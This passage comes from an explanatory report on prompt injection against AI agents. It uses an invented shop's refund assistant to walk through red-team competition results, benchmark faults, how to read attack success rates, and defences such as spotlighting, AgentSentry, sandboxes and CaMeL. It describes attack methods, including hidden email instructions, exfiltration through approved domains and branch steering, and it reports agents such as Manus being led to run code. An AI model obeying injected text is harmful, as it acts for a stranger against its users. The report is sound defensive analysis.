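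The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on every other model. Almost none of the attacks that had succeeded against other models worked on Opus 4.5, and none of those from the open model Qwen3 VL 235B did. A tester who borrows attacks should therefore prefer ones that have succeeded against a strong model. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker can sometimes reuse the same text with small changes.

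Dziemian and colleagues warn that their participants knew more than a real attacker would, because they saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which tool call they had to cause. A thief writing to the invented shop would have to guess the refund tool's name and how it works. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any extra filters. The researchers therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable these models are to a single message.

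That is reasonable as far as the attacker's knowledge goes, but the rates also average in all the beginners' failed experiments. A criminal who had bought a proven attack would start with much better odds. The competition also allowed the attacker only one message per attempt, whereas a customer can write to a shop again and build on its earlier replies.

### The Claude Sonnet 5 bug bounty

A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had Gray Swan run one for a week with expert attackers and 11 new scenarios. The organisers again hid the models' names. Each person could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model, so that nobody could collect repeated prizes for the same trick.

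| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% |

The worst model in the bounty had a rate of 14.29 percent. Anthropic tested its own models without the extra protections in its products, while competitors' models ran in their normal configuration, so the set-up didn't obviously favour Claude. But Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results alongside a product launch. Comparing the rates with those from the earlier competition also wouldn't measure progress, because the scenarios and rules were different.

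For a shop choosing a model, the results for tool use matter most. On these tests, Sonnet 5 had a failure rate of 0.35 percent and Opus 4.8 had no failures, in only four scenarios. Neither figure covers the shop's own refund tool.

### Ordinary work alongside the attacks

An agent that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so testers also measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, with and without hostile text in its input.

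Bhagwatkar and colleagues report results from τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks. Without a defence, attacks succeeded 56 percent of the time and the agent completed 52 percent of its ordinary tasks. A detector that screened for injections stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 7 percent of its tasks. Training a model to resist attacks can have a similar effect. In one experiment by He and colleagues, the share of clean tasks that a small Llama model completed fell from 40 to 15 percent after this training.

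The two measurements can also move in opposite directions. On AgentDojo, the filter that rewrites tool results lowered the share of tasks completed from 83 to 74 percent when there were no attacks, but raised it from 50 to 69 percent when there were. The invented shop would want to know both figures, because the filter shouldn't delete the order number from an honest customer's email, and she should still get her refund even if someone has put hostile text in a field that the assistant reads.

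### Open test tools

The table lists benchmarks that testers can use or copy from, so they don't have to build everything themselves. The descriptions of AgentDyn and AgentHarm follow *StepGuard* (2026).

| Tool | Kind of attack | Work the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Hostile text in tool results | Office tasks, banking, travel, Slack |
| AgentDyn | Hostile text, in tasks that also contain helpful instructions from third parties | Longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life |
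| InjecAgent | Hostile text in prewritten tool results, aimed at direct harm or data theft | Simulated tool calls |
| Agent Security Bench | Several kinds of injection combined | Tasks in two stages with a choice of tools |
| WASP and OS-Harm | Hostile text that reaches the agent through web pages or other content | Operating a browser or computer |
| AgentHarm | Harmful requests from the user | Fraud, cybercrime, harassment |
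| Gray Swan's evaluation kit | The tester's own attacks | The competition's tool, coding and computer scenarios |

AgentDyn's shopping tasks are probably closest to what the invented assistant does. AgentHarm would be of little use to the shop because it tests whether an agent refuses a malicious user, not whether a stranger can misdirect it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using results from InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench in future, and have published a corrected version of AgentDojo.

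Gray Swan has also published 95 attacks from its competition. All worked on Qwen, but none worked on a closed commercial model. The shop would learn very little from passing them if it rents its model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Faults that make a test worthless

The most basic fault is that the hostile text never reaches the model. A spam filter may remove the test email, or the assistant may not look up the order whose delivery note contains the attack. The assistant then gets a perfect score, but so would a version with no defences. Testers should therefore run the same attacks without the defences, or with a weaker model, and expect some to succeed. For its browser tests, Anthropic selected only scenarios in which the model always sees the attack.

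A low attack success rate can also mean that the harmful action was impossible, for example because the dummy refund tool was broken. AgentDojo checks for this by giving the attacker's task to the agent as an ordinary request. If the agent can't complete the task even then, a failed attack is not evidence that the agent resisted it.

The test software may also carry out part of the attack itself. Agent Security Bench added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely, the attack success rate fell from 73.6 to 9.25 percent. Testers can detect this fault in the logs, which contain tools that the agent never requested.

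Sometimes the hostile text replaces information the agent needs. In one AgentDojo task, it overwrote the amounts on a bill the agent was supposed to pay, so the agent failed the task whether or not it obeyed the attacker. Testers can detect this by putting harmless text in the same place and seeing whether the task still fails.

Scoring rules can be just as misleading. Another AgentDojo task asked the agent to send a summary to a particular person, and the scoring code checked that her inbox had gained exactly one message. An agent that sent the right summary and one extra message failed. Fixing such problems raised the share of ordinary tasks completed under attack from 61 to 72 percent. Agent Security Bench was too lenient, giving full marks to a model that simply called every available tool. Testers usually find faults like these by reading a few dozen logs and comparing them with the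 scores.

Finally, the testers may have attacked a different product from the one that customers get. In Anthropic's browser tests, attackers hijacked its Mythos 5 model in 71 of 129 scenarios without the product's safeguards, which are protections outside the model, and in none with the safeguards on. Either result would mislead a company that used the other configuration, so testers should record the model version, prompt, tools and safeguards with every result.

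## Reading attack success rates

A vendor might tell the invented shop that prompt injections succeed against its assistant 4.7 percent of the time. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how often an attacker can try, how many different situations the testers covered, and how much hostile email the shop receives.

### From one try to many

If an attack succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

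1 − (1 − p)^k

The 4.7 percent figure was measured on a model that Anthropic has since replaced. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports it as the success rate of a single very strong attack in a Gray Swan benchmark. From that rate, the formula gives 38 percent for ten tries and 99 percent for a hundred, but the benchmark results were 33.6 and 63 percent.

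The formula overshoots because 4.7 percent is an average over scenarios of different difficulty. The average would be the same in a test with only two scenarios, one where attacks succeed 9.4 percent of the time and one where they never do. After ten tries, the attacker would have a 63 percent chance of success in the first scenario and none in the second, or 31 percent on average. After a hundred tries, he would almost certainly have succeeded in the first, but the average could not rise above 50 percent however many times he tried. The results for Opus 4.5 look like a milder version of this.

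Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success, so the same check can be done on other tests. The table shows the results of applying the formula to the card's figures for models that reason before acting and have no extra safeguards.

| Test | Success per attempt | Tries per scenario | Formula | Scenarios with a success |
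|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 (33%) |
| Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 81 of 129 (63%) |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 11 of 129 (9%) |

The computer test has the most uneven results. A rate of 0.54 percent over 2,800 attempts means about 15 attacks succeeded, all in one scenario. The rate was about 7.5 percent in that scenario and zero in the other 13. A company whose product resembled that scenario would greatly underestimate its risk if it relied on the average. The shop should therefore ask for both the average and the rate in the worst scenario, and for a description of the scenarios in which attacks succeeded.

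The formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker who learns from each failure may have better odds with his fifth email than with his first. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 commercial models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker adapted. The success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18 percent for single messages to about 73 percent for conversations. The rate against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite fell from a relatively high level for single messages to about 8 percent for conversations, the lowest of any model tested.

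In Cisco's tests, the attackers sent messages directly to the models, so the percentages don't apply to hostile text in an email. But the change in ranking should worry anyone who uses single-try scores to choose a model for a product that strangers can write to repeatedly.

### What a clean test allows

Vendors often report that no attack succeeded, but the true success rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the highest rate still reasonably consistent with the result, because at any higher rate at least 95 percent of n-trial tests would have produced a success.

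In Anthropic's browser tests with safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3 percent of similar scenarios. Under the same safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in one of 129 scenarios. With one success, the numerator rises from 3 to about 4.7, so the limit is 3.7 percent. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

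The ten tries allowed in each scenario aren't independent, because they repeat the same task on the same page. Dividing 3 by all 1,290 tries would therefore give a misleadingly low limit of 0.23 percent. Results can cluster strongly within a scenario, as in the computer test, where all 15 successes came from one of the 14 scenarios.

To support a claim that fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeds, a tester needs about 3,000 trials in which no attack succeeds, and the attacks have to differ in more than wording. Automated attackers tend to repeat one trick in new words, as He and colleagues found, and 3,000 versions of the same trick may provide little more evidence than a few dozen.

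The same limitation applies to the public contest in which about 6,000 emails failed to extract secrets from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. The rule would give 0.05 percent, but every email went to one assistant protecting one set of secrets. The contest used $500 of model input and output (Willison, 2026), or about 8 cents per email. At that price, the invented shop could run 3,000 trials for about $250, but writing 3,000 different attacks would be far harder.

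The rule also assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones. This assumption can fail because testers sample from the attacks they know, while a real attacker will look for any attack that works.

### A year of email at the invented shop

The useful number for the shop is the expected number of hijacks per year, which is the number of emails it receives in a year multiplied by the share that are hostile and by the attack success rate.

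Suppose the shop receives 200,000 emails a year and one in a thousand contains an injection, which makes 200 attacks. If each has a 0.2 percent chance of succeeding, the single-try rate for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, the shop should expect 0.4 hijacks a year, or two every five years. The chance of at least one in a given year is about 33 percent if the attacks are independent. Anthropic's card gives a single-try rate of 3.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which would mean about six hijacks a year.

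The shop can also work backwards to find how much testing it needs. To expect fewer than one hijack a year from 200 attacks, it needs an attack success rate below 0.5 percent. Supporting that rate takes about 600 independent trials in which no attack succeeds. If no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, the result would still be consistent with four or five hijacks a year.

The share of messages that are hostile is the least reliable number in this calculation, because one in a thousand is an invented figure. The shop would have to estimate its own from its mail. The benchmark rate may also be too high or too low. Gray Swan's attacks had already worked on several models, so an ordinary fraudster's own attacks would probably succeed less often. But Gray Swan didn't test the shop's refund tool, which could be easier to exploit than the systems it did test.

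A steady average also doesn't account for attackers reusing an attack that works. In the 11 browser scenarios where attackers succeeded against Opus 5, about 43 percent of their attempts worked. A thief who found an equally effective email for the shop's assistant could send it from 100 accounts and get about 43 refunds before anyone noticed. The expected number of hijacks is therefore a reasonable estimate for scattered attempts by strangers, but a poor one for organised fraud.

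### What the 2026 system cards report

Anthropic's cards contain the most detailed figures. The first three rows below show the chance of at least one success within 15 tries on versions of Gray Swan's benchmark, which uses attacks from its public competitions. The last two rows show the share of individual attacks that succeeded. The OpenAI figures come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the second row comes from Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1.

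| Test | Newer model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% |
| Gray Swan, 1,804 attacks | Claude Fable 5.1: 1.0% | Claude Opus 5: 4.8% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, no safeguards | Claude Opus 5: 3.70% | Claude Opus 4.8: 31.5% |
| OpenAI's own indirect test | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% |

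Each row shows a large improvement within one company, and most of these models came out within a few months of each other. Fable 5.1 was weakest when operating a computer through its screen, where attackers succeeded 4.1 percent of the time within 15 tries. The rate was 0.3 percent for coding and zero for calling tools, which is what the invented assistant does.

Very low attack success rates are usually based on few successful attacks. Anthropic reports five in 7,124 runs of Fable 5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark. If those runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.16 percent. A rival model with eight successes in the same number of runs would have a measured rate 60 percent higher, but it might be no more vulnerable.

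OpenAI reports its own results as the share of attacks that the model resisted. Astra's failures fell by a factor of about 18, but on this measure its score rose by less than four points, from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. The same presentation can also make a weaker model look almost as good as a stronger one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 percent of indirect attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If both scores come from the same version of the test, a company that read about Astra and then rented GPT-6 Sol would get nearly 14 times as many failures as it would with Astra.

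### Why figures from different tests don't compare

A benchmark's contents can change while its name stays the same. On Gray Swan's benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate within 15 tries is 20.0 percent in Anthropic's July card and 27.0 percent in OpenAI's September card. Opus 5's rate rose from 2.0 to 4.8 percent between Anthropic's July and September cards. Gray Swan had added scenarios and hundreds of newer attacks in the meantime, which probably explains most of the change. Fable 5.1's September rate is almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's on the same attacks, but comparing it with Opus 5's July rate would show a drop of only half.

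The product under test can change too. Anthropic uses classifiers that detect certain requests related to hacking or biology and reroute them to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the July coding test, which left out this rerouting, 0.56 percent of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. The rate was 2.68 percent in the September test, where rerouting was on and Opus 4.8 answered 57 percent of the requests. The number of scenarios with a successful attack rose from 13 to 27 out of 40.

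The effect was even larger for Fable 5.1. Attackers succeeded 9.26 percent of the time in the coding test, but Opus 4.8 answered 95 percent of the requests. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A customer who buys access to Fable 5.1 gets both models, so the 9.26 percent figure is the relevant one for a coding product, even though it is weak evidence about Fable 5.1 itself.

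Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing, so a vendor could truthfully quote very different rates for the same model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and an attacker allowed 200 attempts would have succeeded at least once 78.6 percent of the time.

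A laboratory's own tests can even rank models in the opposite order from an outside benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's results for indirect attacks on its three GPT-5.6 models. Attacks succeeded most often against Sol, the most capable model, at 3.77 percent, followed by Terra at 3.32 percent and Luna at 2.94 percent. On Gray Swan's benchmark in Anthropic's July card, Sol had the lowest rate at 20.0 percent, followed by Terra at 30.4 percent and Luna at 43.9 percent. Neither company explains the difference, but OpenAI trains its models against the automated attacker it uses in its own tests, which may have helped the smaller models more there than elsewhere.

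An attack success rate depends on the attacker as well as the model. In a copy of the Gray Swan competition, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, beat the older GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios that it hadn't practised on. Human testers succeeded against the same model in only a small share of the scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). Gray Swan has since built a stronger version of the tool it uses for Anthropic's coding tests, and Anthropic plans to make this its main coding benchmark. Anthropic warns that the new rates are high in absolute terms, so its next coding figures may look worse even if the models have improved.

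Companies define a successful attack differently. Gray Swan counts harmful actions, such as deleting data or moving money. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* requires the attacker to extract private information from conversations he hasn't seen, using the same attack across many of them. Google says this is harder than getting the model to misbehave in some general way. A 5 percent success rate on Google's test could therefore reflect a more vulnerable model than the same rate on an easier test.

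Some companies give no comparable figure. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, covered prompt injection only for connectors, which link a model to outside services, and only with attacks OpenAI already knew. OpenAI has since dropped that test because recent models score too well on it. That is a good reason to replace a test, but outsiders now can't follow one series of results from 2025 to the present.

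The most reliable comparison is between two models in the same row of the same table, tested with the same attacks and settings. The Gray Swan benchmark also allows a cautious comparison between results reported separately. Fable 5.1's 1.0 percent and Astra's 8.5 percent come from almost the same number of attacks, drawn from the same competitions. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its protections against injection. Fable 5.1 therefore probably resists these particular attacks better, but that doesn't mean a refund assistant built on it would be eight times safer than one built on Astra.

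### Whether the problem is nearly solved

After Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called the result a big deal, given OpenAI's view in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Boris Cherny of Anthropic made a smaller claim, calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

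The optimistic view is based on measured attack success rates, which have fallen quickly. In Anthropic's browser test without safeguards, the share of successful attempts fell from 50.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 3.70 percent for Opus 5. SecurityWeek reports that the success rate of one adaptive attack in an email scenario fell from 99.8 percent against Google's Gemini 2.0 to 53.6 percent against Gemini 2.5. Willison now thinks the laboratories' training makes attacks much harder.

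The claim that browser attacks are solved rests on 129 scenarios in which no attack succeeded, which is weaker evidence than it seems. The true success rate could still be as high as 2.3 percent. The scenarios also tested Anthropic's own products with its strongest safeguards switched on, and a business that rents only the model doesn't get those safeguards. The attacks may also have been out of date. According to Anthropic's September card, testers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and then ran them on newer models. If the July test used the same set, which seems likely, nobody had tuned those attacks to Opus 5 or its safeguards. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-perfect scores often collapsed once someone tuned attacks to them. Anthropic had planned a live bug bounty on Opus 5 but was still setting it up when the card came out.

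The pessimistic view rests on David C's argument that training can make a model less likely to obey a stranger but can't guarantee that it never will. The failure of many published defences supports him. But his argument applies equally to a model that fails once in ten million attempts and one that fails every day, and a shop could reasonably accept the first.

OpenAI's later results fit both views. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect attacks in the company's test, but on Gray Swan's test it failed within 15 tries 8.5 percent of the time. In the same card, OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its separate tests of whether Astra respects restrictions did not establish that the model would respect every restriction elsewhere. The same caution applies to injection tests.

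Attacks also keep succeeding in new tests. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security firm PromptArmor, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor claims to have successfully attacked leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark has managed. The firm sells AI risk assessments, so it has an interest in alarming results. Still, new scenarios test the optimistic view better than repeating familiar attacks does.

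On this evidence, injection has become much harder against the best models, but the problem isn't solved, even for browsers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described an earlier attack success rate of 1 percent against Anthropic's browser agent as a meaningful risk. At that rate, 200 hostile emails a year would lead to two hijacks at the invented shop. The case that the problem is nearly solved would be much stronger if no attack succeeded in several thousand separate scenarios, against attackers who had months to study the finished product. None of these system cards reports such a test.

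## Limiting what a hijacked model can do

Even if the invented shop rents one of the most resistant models, it should plan for the possibility that a hostile email succeeds. Training, marked text and classifiers make this less likely, but a new attack can raise the odds again. Limits in the surrounding software restrict what the program will do no matter what the model writes, so they still apply after an attacker has hijacked the model.

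### Training the model to ignore embedded instructions

Developers can train a model on simulated attacks. AI companies mostly keep their methods private, but Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) published both their training method and the resulting models in *Meta-SecAlign*. They first give untrusted text a separate message type from the developer's and the user's. They then take an ordinary exercise and add an unrelated instruction to its data. For example, the exercise might ask for a recipe for the dish named in the data, and the data might name an omelette and then ask about the origins of yoga. The good answer is an omelette recipe, and the bad answer is a history of yoga.

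For each pair of answers, the training lowers this quantity:

−log σ(β × [log(p(good)/p₀(good)) − log(p(bad)/p₀(bad))])

In this formula, p is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, p₀ is the probability the original model assigns to it, β is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the model's preference for the good answer grows stronger than the original's. The comparison with the original also limits how far the model drifts from its earlier behaviour.

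An earlier training method, SecAlign, made the model much worse at agent work. Its training examples always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, which in an agent is often the user's actual request. Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before this training and 6.2 percent after it. No attack succeeded after the training, so a developer who measured only security would have missed the problem.

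Chen and colleagues moved about half of the added instructions to the start of the data and used the model's own answers as examples. Attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.7 percent before this training. The agent also completed more of its tasks, reaching 84.5 percent, but that improvement was specific to this model, which had often failed to produce a usable tool call. Task completion fell by one or two percentage points for three other models.

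The trained model costs nothing extra to run but remains weak against adaptive attacks. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of simple instructions, an attack tuned to the model's internals succeeded 47.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for fixed attacks. A thief emailing the shop can't see those internals, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attacks using search or reinforcement learning also work against their model, and they conclude that prompt injection "is not solved".

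This training is poorly suited to customer service. It relies on the software to identify which text the model should obey, but an honest customer's refund request arrives in the same kind of email as an attacker's instructions. A model that ignored every request in an email would be useless to the shop. Chen and colleagues say they can't protect an agent that must work out for itself which part of its input to follow.

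### Marking untrusted text

A shop that rents its model usually can't retrain it, but it can change how it presents emails to the model. Microsoft researchers call this spotlighting. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tests three versions. The simplest puts a marker before and after the untrusted text. Another puts a special character between all the words. The third converts the text into a standard computer encoding that capable models can read. In each version, the prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the marked text.

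In one experiment, 1,000 synthetic documents contained an instruction to forget earlier instructions and answer with a single keyword. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed it in more than half of the cases. A plain warning barely helped, while markers at the start and end of the document cut the attack's success rate by about half. Placing markers between the words reduced the rate to about 3 percent for summaries. Encoding the text reduced it to zero, but GPT-3.5 then performed much worse on ordinary tasks, while GPT-4 still performed well.

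These results come from 2023 models and one simple attack, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. Hines and colleagues advise against relying on start and end markers, because an attacker who learns the markers can add his own. Prompt-based defences also did badly against the tuned attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

Spotlighting was designed to give the model a continuous signal of where text came from, but it may work for a different reason. Google tried a version that inserts markers every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that it worked mainly by disrupting how the model splits the attacker's words into tokens. The protection therefore depends on how the model splits a particular text, and the Google researchers expected it to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

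### Classifiers and false alarms

A classifier screens text for attacks, but EchoLeak got past Microsoft's because its email read like a note to an employee. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks what caused an action instead of judging the text alone. Suppose the invented assistant has read an email and is about to pay a refund. The software saves the state at that moment, removes the instructions from the email but keeps the facts, and runs the model again without carrying out any actions. If the model still proposes the refund, the facts in the email probably support it. If it doesn't, the refund probably depended on the instructions, and the assistant continues with the cleaned email.

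In tests on AgentDojo, Zhang and colleagues observed no successful attacks, and the agent completed an average of 76.1 percent of its tasks under attack. The method raised false alarms on 2.06 to 5.15 percent of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. Those rates match two and five of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, so they are rough estimates.

A small false alarm rate can still create a lot of work. At these rates, the shop's 200,000 emails a year would produce about 4,000 to 10,000 false alarms. Even if the software caught all 200 hostile emails, more than 95 percent of alarms would be false. AgentSentry cleans a suspicious email and carries on, so most customers whose emails were wrongly flagged might still get their refunds. A classifier that blocks suspicious emails would leave thousands of honest ones for the staff to read.

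The shop can also combine defences, but multiplying their failure rates would probably understate the risk. A model that follows 2 percent of hostile emails and a classifier that misses 10 percent would together let through 0.2 percent if their failures were unrelated. The failures are probably related, because an email that reads like ordinary business is hard for both to recognise as hostile.

### Manus: a warning after the code had run

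Recognising an attack doesn't help much if the agent has already acted. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test of Manus, an agent that can read a user's Gmail. Researchers at Salt Labs sent an email with hidden instructions, and Manus reported the instructions as malicious. But the researchers concluded that Manus had been trying to follow them when a security mechanism stopped it.

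Salt Labs then emailed harmless code in disguised form. While decoding the email to see what it contained, the agent ran the code on a server. Manus warned the user only afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty, and the attack no longer works. The researchers ran only a basic statement, so the test didn't show how much an attacker could have reached from that server.

A late warning may help a user change a password, but it can't bring back data that the code has already sent. At the invented shop, any check on an email has to finish before the program pays a refund. It also has to finish before steps that seem preparatory, such as opening an attachment or decoding a file.

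### Limits that don't depend on the model

The shop can build least privilege into its tools. The refund tool could accept only orders belonging to the verified sender, pay no more than the purchase price, and refund each order only once. If a hijacked model requested $5,000 for a $40 kettle, the tool would reject the request.

The shop can also estimate the cost of the remaining attacks. If the average order is $40, a thief who got 43 refunds from 100 accounts would make about $1,700, but he would first have to place 100 genuine orders. Without the limits, the loss would depend on whatever refund amounts the model wrote.

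A sandbox limits what code can reach. For example, a tool that shrinks customers' photos could run in a sandbox that contains only the photo and has no network access. An attacker who gets code to run there can't steal customer records or send data out.

These limits work only if the boundary is in the right place. Willison lists several misplaced boundaries in *The Summer of Johann*. OpenAI's Codex Web could connect only to a list of approved domains, but the list included a Microsoft domain on which anyone can rent a server. Anthropic's file server for MCP checked only whether a file's path began with the name of the permitted folder, so permission for a folder called "orders" would also cover one called "orders-private". The Amp coding agent could change its own configuration, which let an attacker run any command.

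The email program Superhuman had a similar problem with an approved domain. Willison explains in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* that the program could load images from Google's document site, which also hosts Google Forms. A form records data that arrives in a web request, so a hostile email could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of private emails to the attacker's form. Superhuman has fixed the flaw. Companies should approve exact addresses where they can, and check whether anyone else can receive data there. They should also keep the files that define the limits where the agent can't change them.

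One set of limits is enough for the shop's assistant because it does only one job. A general assistant does a different job for each request, and limits loose enough for every job would also let an attacker do a lot. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates limits from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, and asks the user to confirm them. The program then compares each tool call with lists of permitted and forbidden commands, files and network addresses. It blocks calls that match both lists and asks the user about calls that match neither.

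On three benchmarks with hostile text in web pages and other retrieved content, ClawGuard stopped every attack on all five models tested, though the models already resisted at least 92.78 percent of these attacks without it. ClawGuard did less well when the attack was in a skill or a tool description, where instructions are normal. It raised the average share of attacks stopped from 57 to 87 percent for skills, and from 62 to 90 percent and 76 to 94 percent on two MCP benchmarks. ClawGuard relies on a language model to approve each new skill, and an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

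### CaMeL on the invented assistant

Limits on individual tools can't prevent every harmful combination of permitted actions. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, fixes the sequence of actions before the agent reads any untrusted text. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, one to plan and one to read the untrusted text.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL works. The planning model turns a trusted request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. In the invented shop, the trusted request is the shop's own standing instruction to handle the next email under its refund policy. The planner might write this:

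```
email  = read_next_email()
order  = find_order(email.sender)
reason = reader("Why is the customer writing?", email.body,
                choices=["damaged", "wrong item", "other"])

if reason != "other" and order.days_since_delivery <= 30:
    pay_refund(order.number, order.price)
    send_reply(email.sender, refund_message)
else:
    forward_to_staff(email)
```

The planner never receives the email. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. At the third step, it passes the email's text to the reading model, which has no tools. Whatever the reading model outputs becomes the value of "reason".

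The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. For example, the labels show that the price came from the shop's database and the reason came from a stranger. Labels carry over when the program combines values. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for a similar Microsoft design. Only people who may read every part of a combined text may read the whole, and anyone who could have written any part is treated as a possible author of the whole. If Anna and the staff may read one order, and Ben and the staff may read another, only the staff may read a message containing both.

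Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or blocks the call. The policy for refunds could require the order number and amount to come from the shop's database. The policy for replies could require that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message.

Suppose an email tells the assistant to look up another customer's address. The planner has already written the plan, which contains no such step. The reader may follow the instruction, but it can only return one of three reasons. At worst, it reports a damaged item when the email mentions none, and the sender gets a refund for his own order. He could have got the same refund by lying about a cracked lid. With this plan, prompt injection gives a thief nothing he couldn't get by ordinary fraud, no matter how he words the email. This assumes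 that the shop has verified the sender's address, which mail servers can help with.

### Results and costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL resisted attacks on AgentDojo much better than spotlighting did, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. They also extended AgentDojo to groups of agents that assign one another tasks and tested five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent when each agent used it. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, worked on this study and the computer-use study below, but both also report attacks that work against CaMeL.

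*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer picture of CaMeL's overhead by applying it to agents that look at a screen, click and type. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for everything that might appear there. The average plan contained 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 on AgentDojo. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

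The loss of ability was larger. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 31 on the first try and 62 within five tries. The paper bases its claim of retaining up to 57 percent of performance on the second figure, which a user would get only if something could identify the successful try. The paper also reports an improvement of up to 19 percent for a small model, again counting the best of several tries.

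### What a fixed plan doesn't stop

An attacker can still corrupt the content that passes through the plan. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the reader produce an empty summary, which the program then sends as planned. An assistant like bunq's, which shows the user an overview of transactions, could still display a phishing message written by a stranger, because displaying the overview is part of the plan.

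The attacker can also influence which branch the program takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already contained a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. As defences, the researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's code and having a second model check the first. Some attacks still got through, and the second model raised token use to 6.57 times that of the unprotected agent.

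Policies help less when a model works by clicking on a screen than when it handles email. A policy can classify a call to the refund tool as a payment, but the position of a click doesn't show what the click will do.

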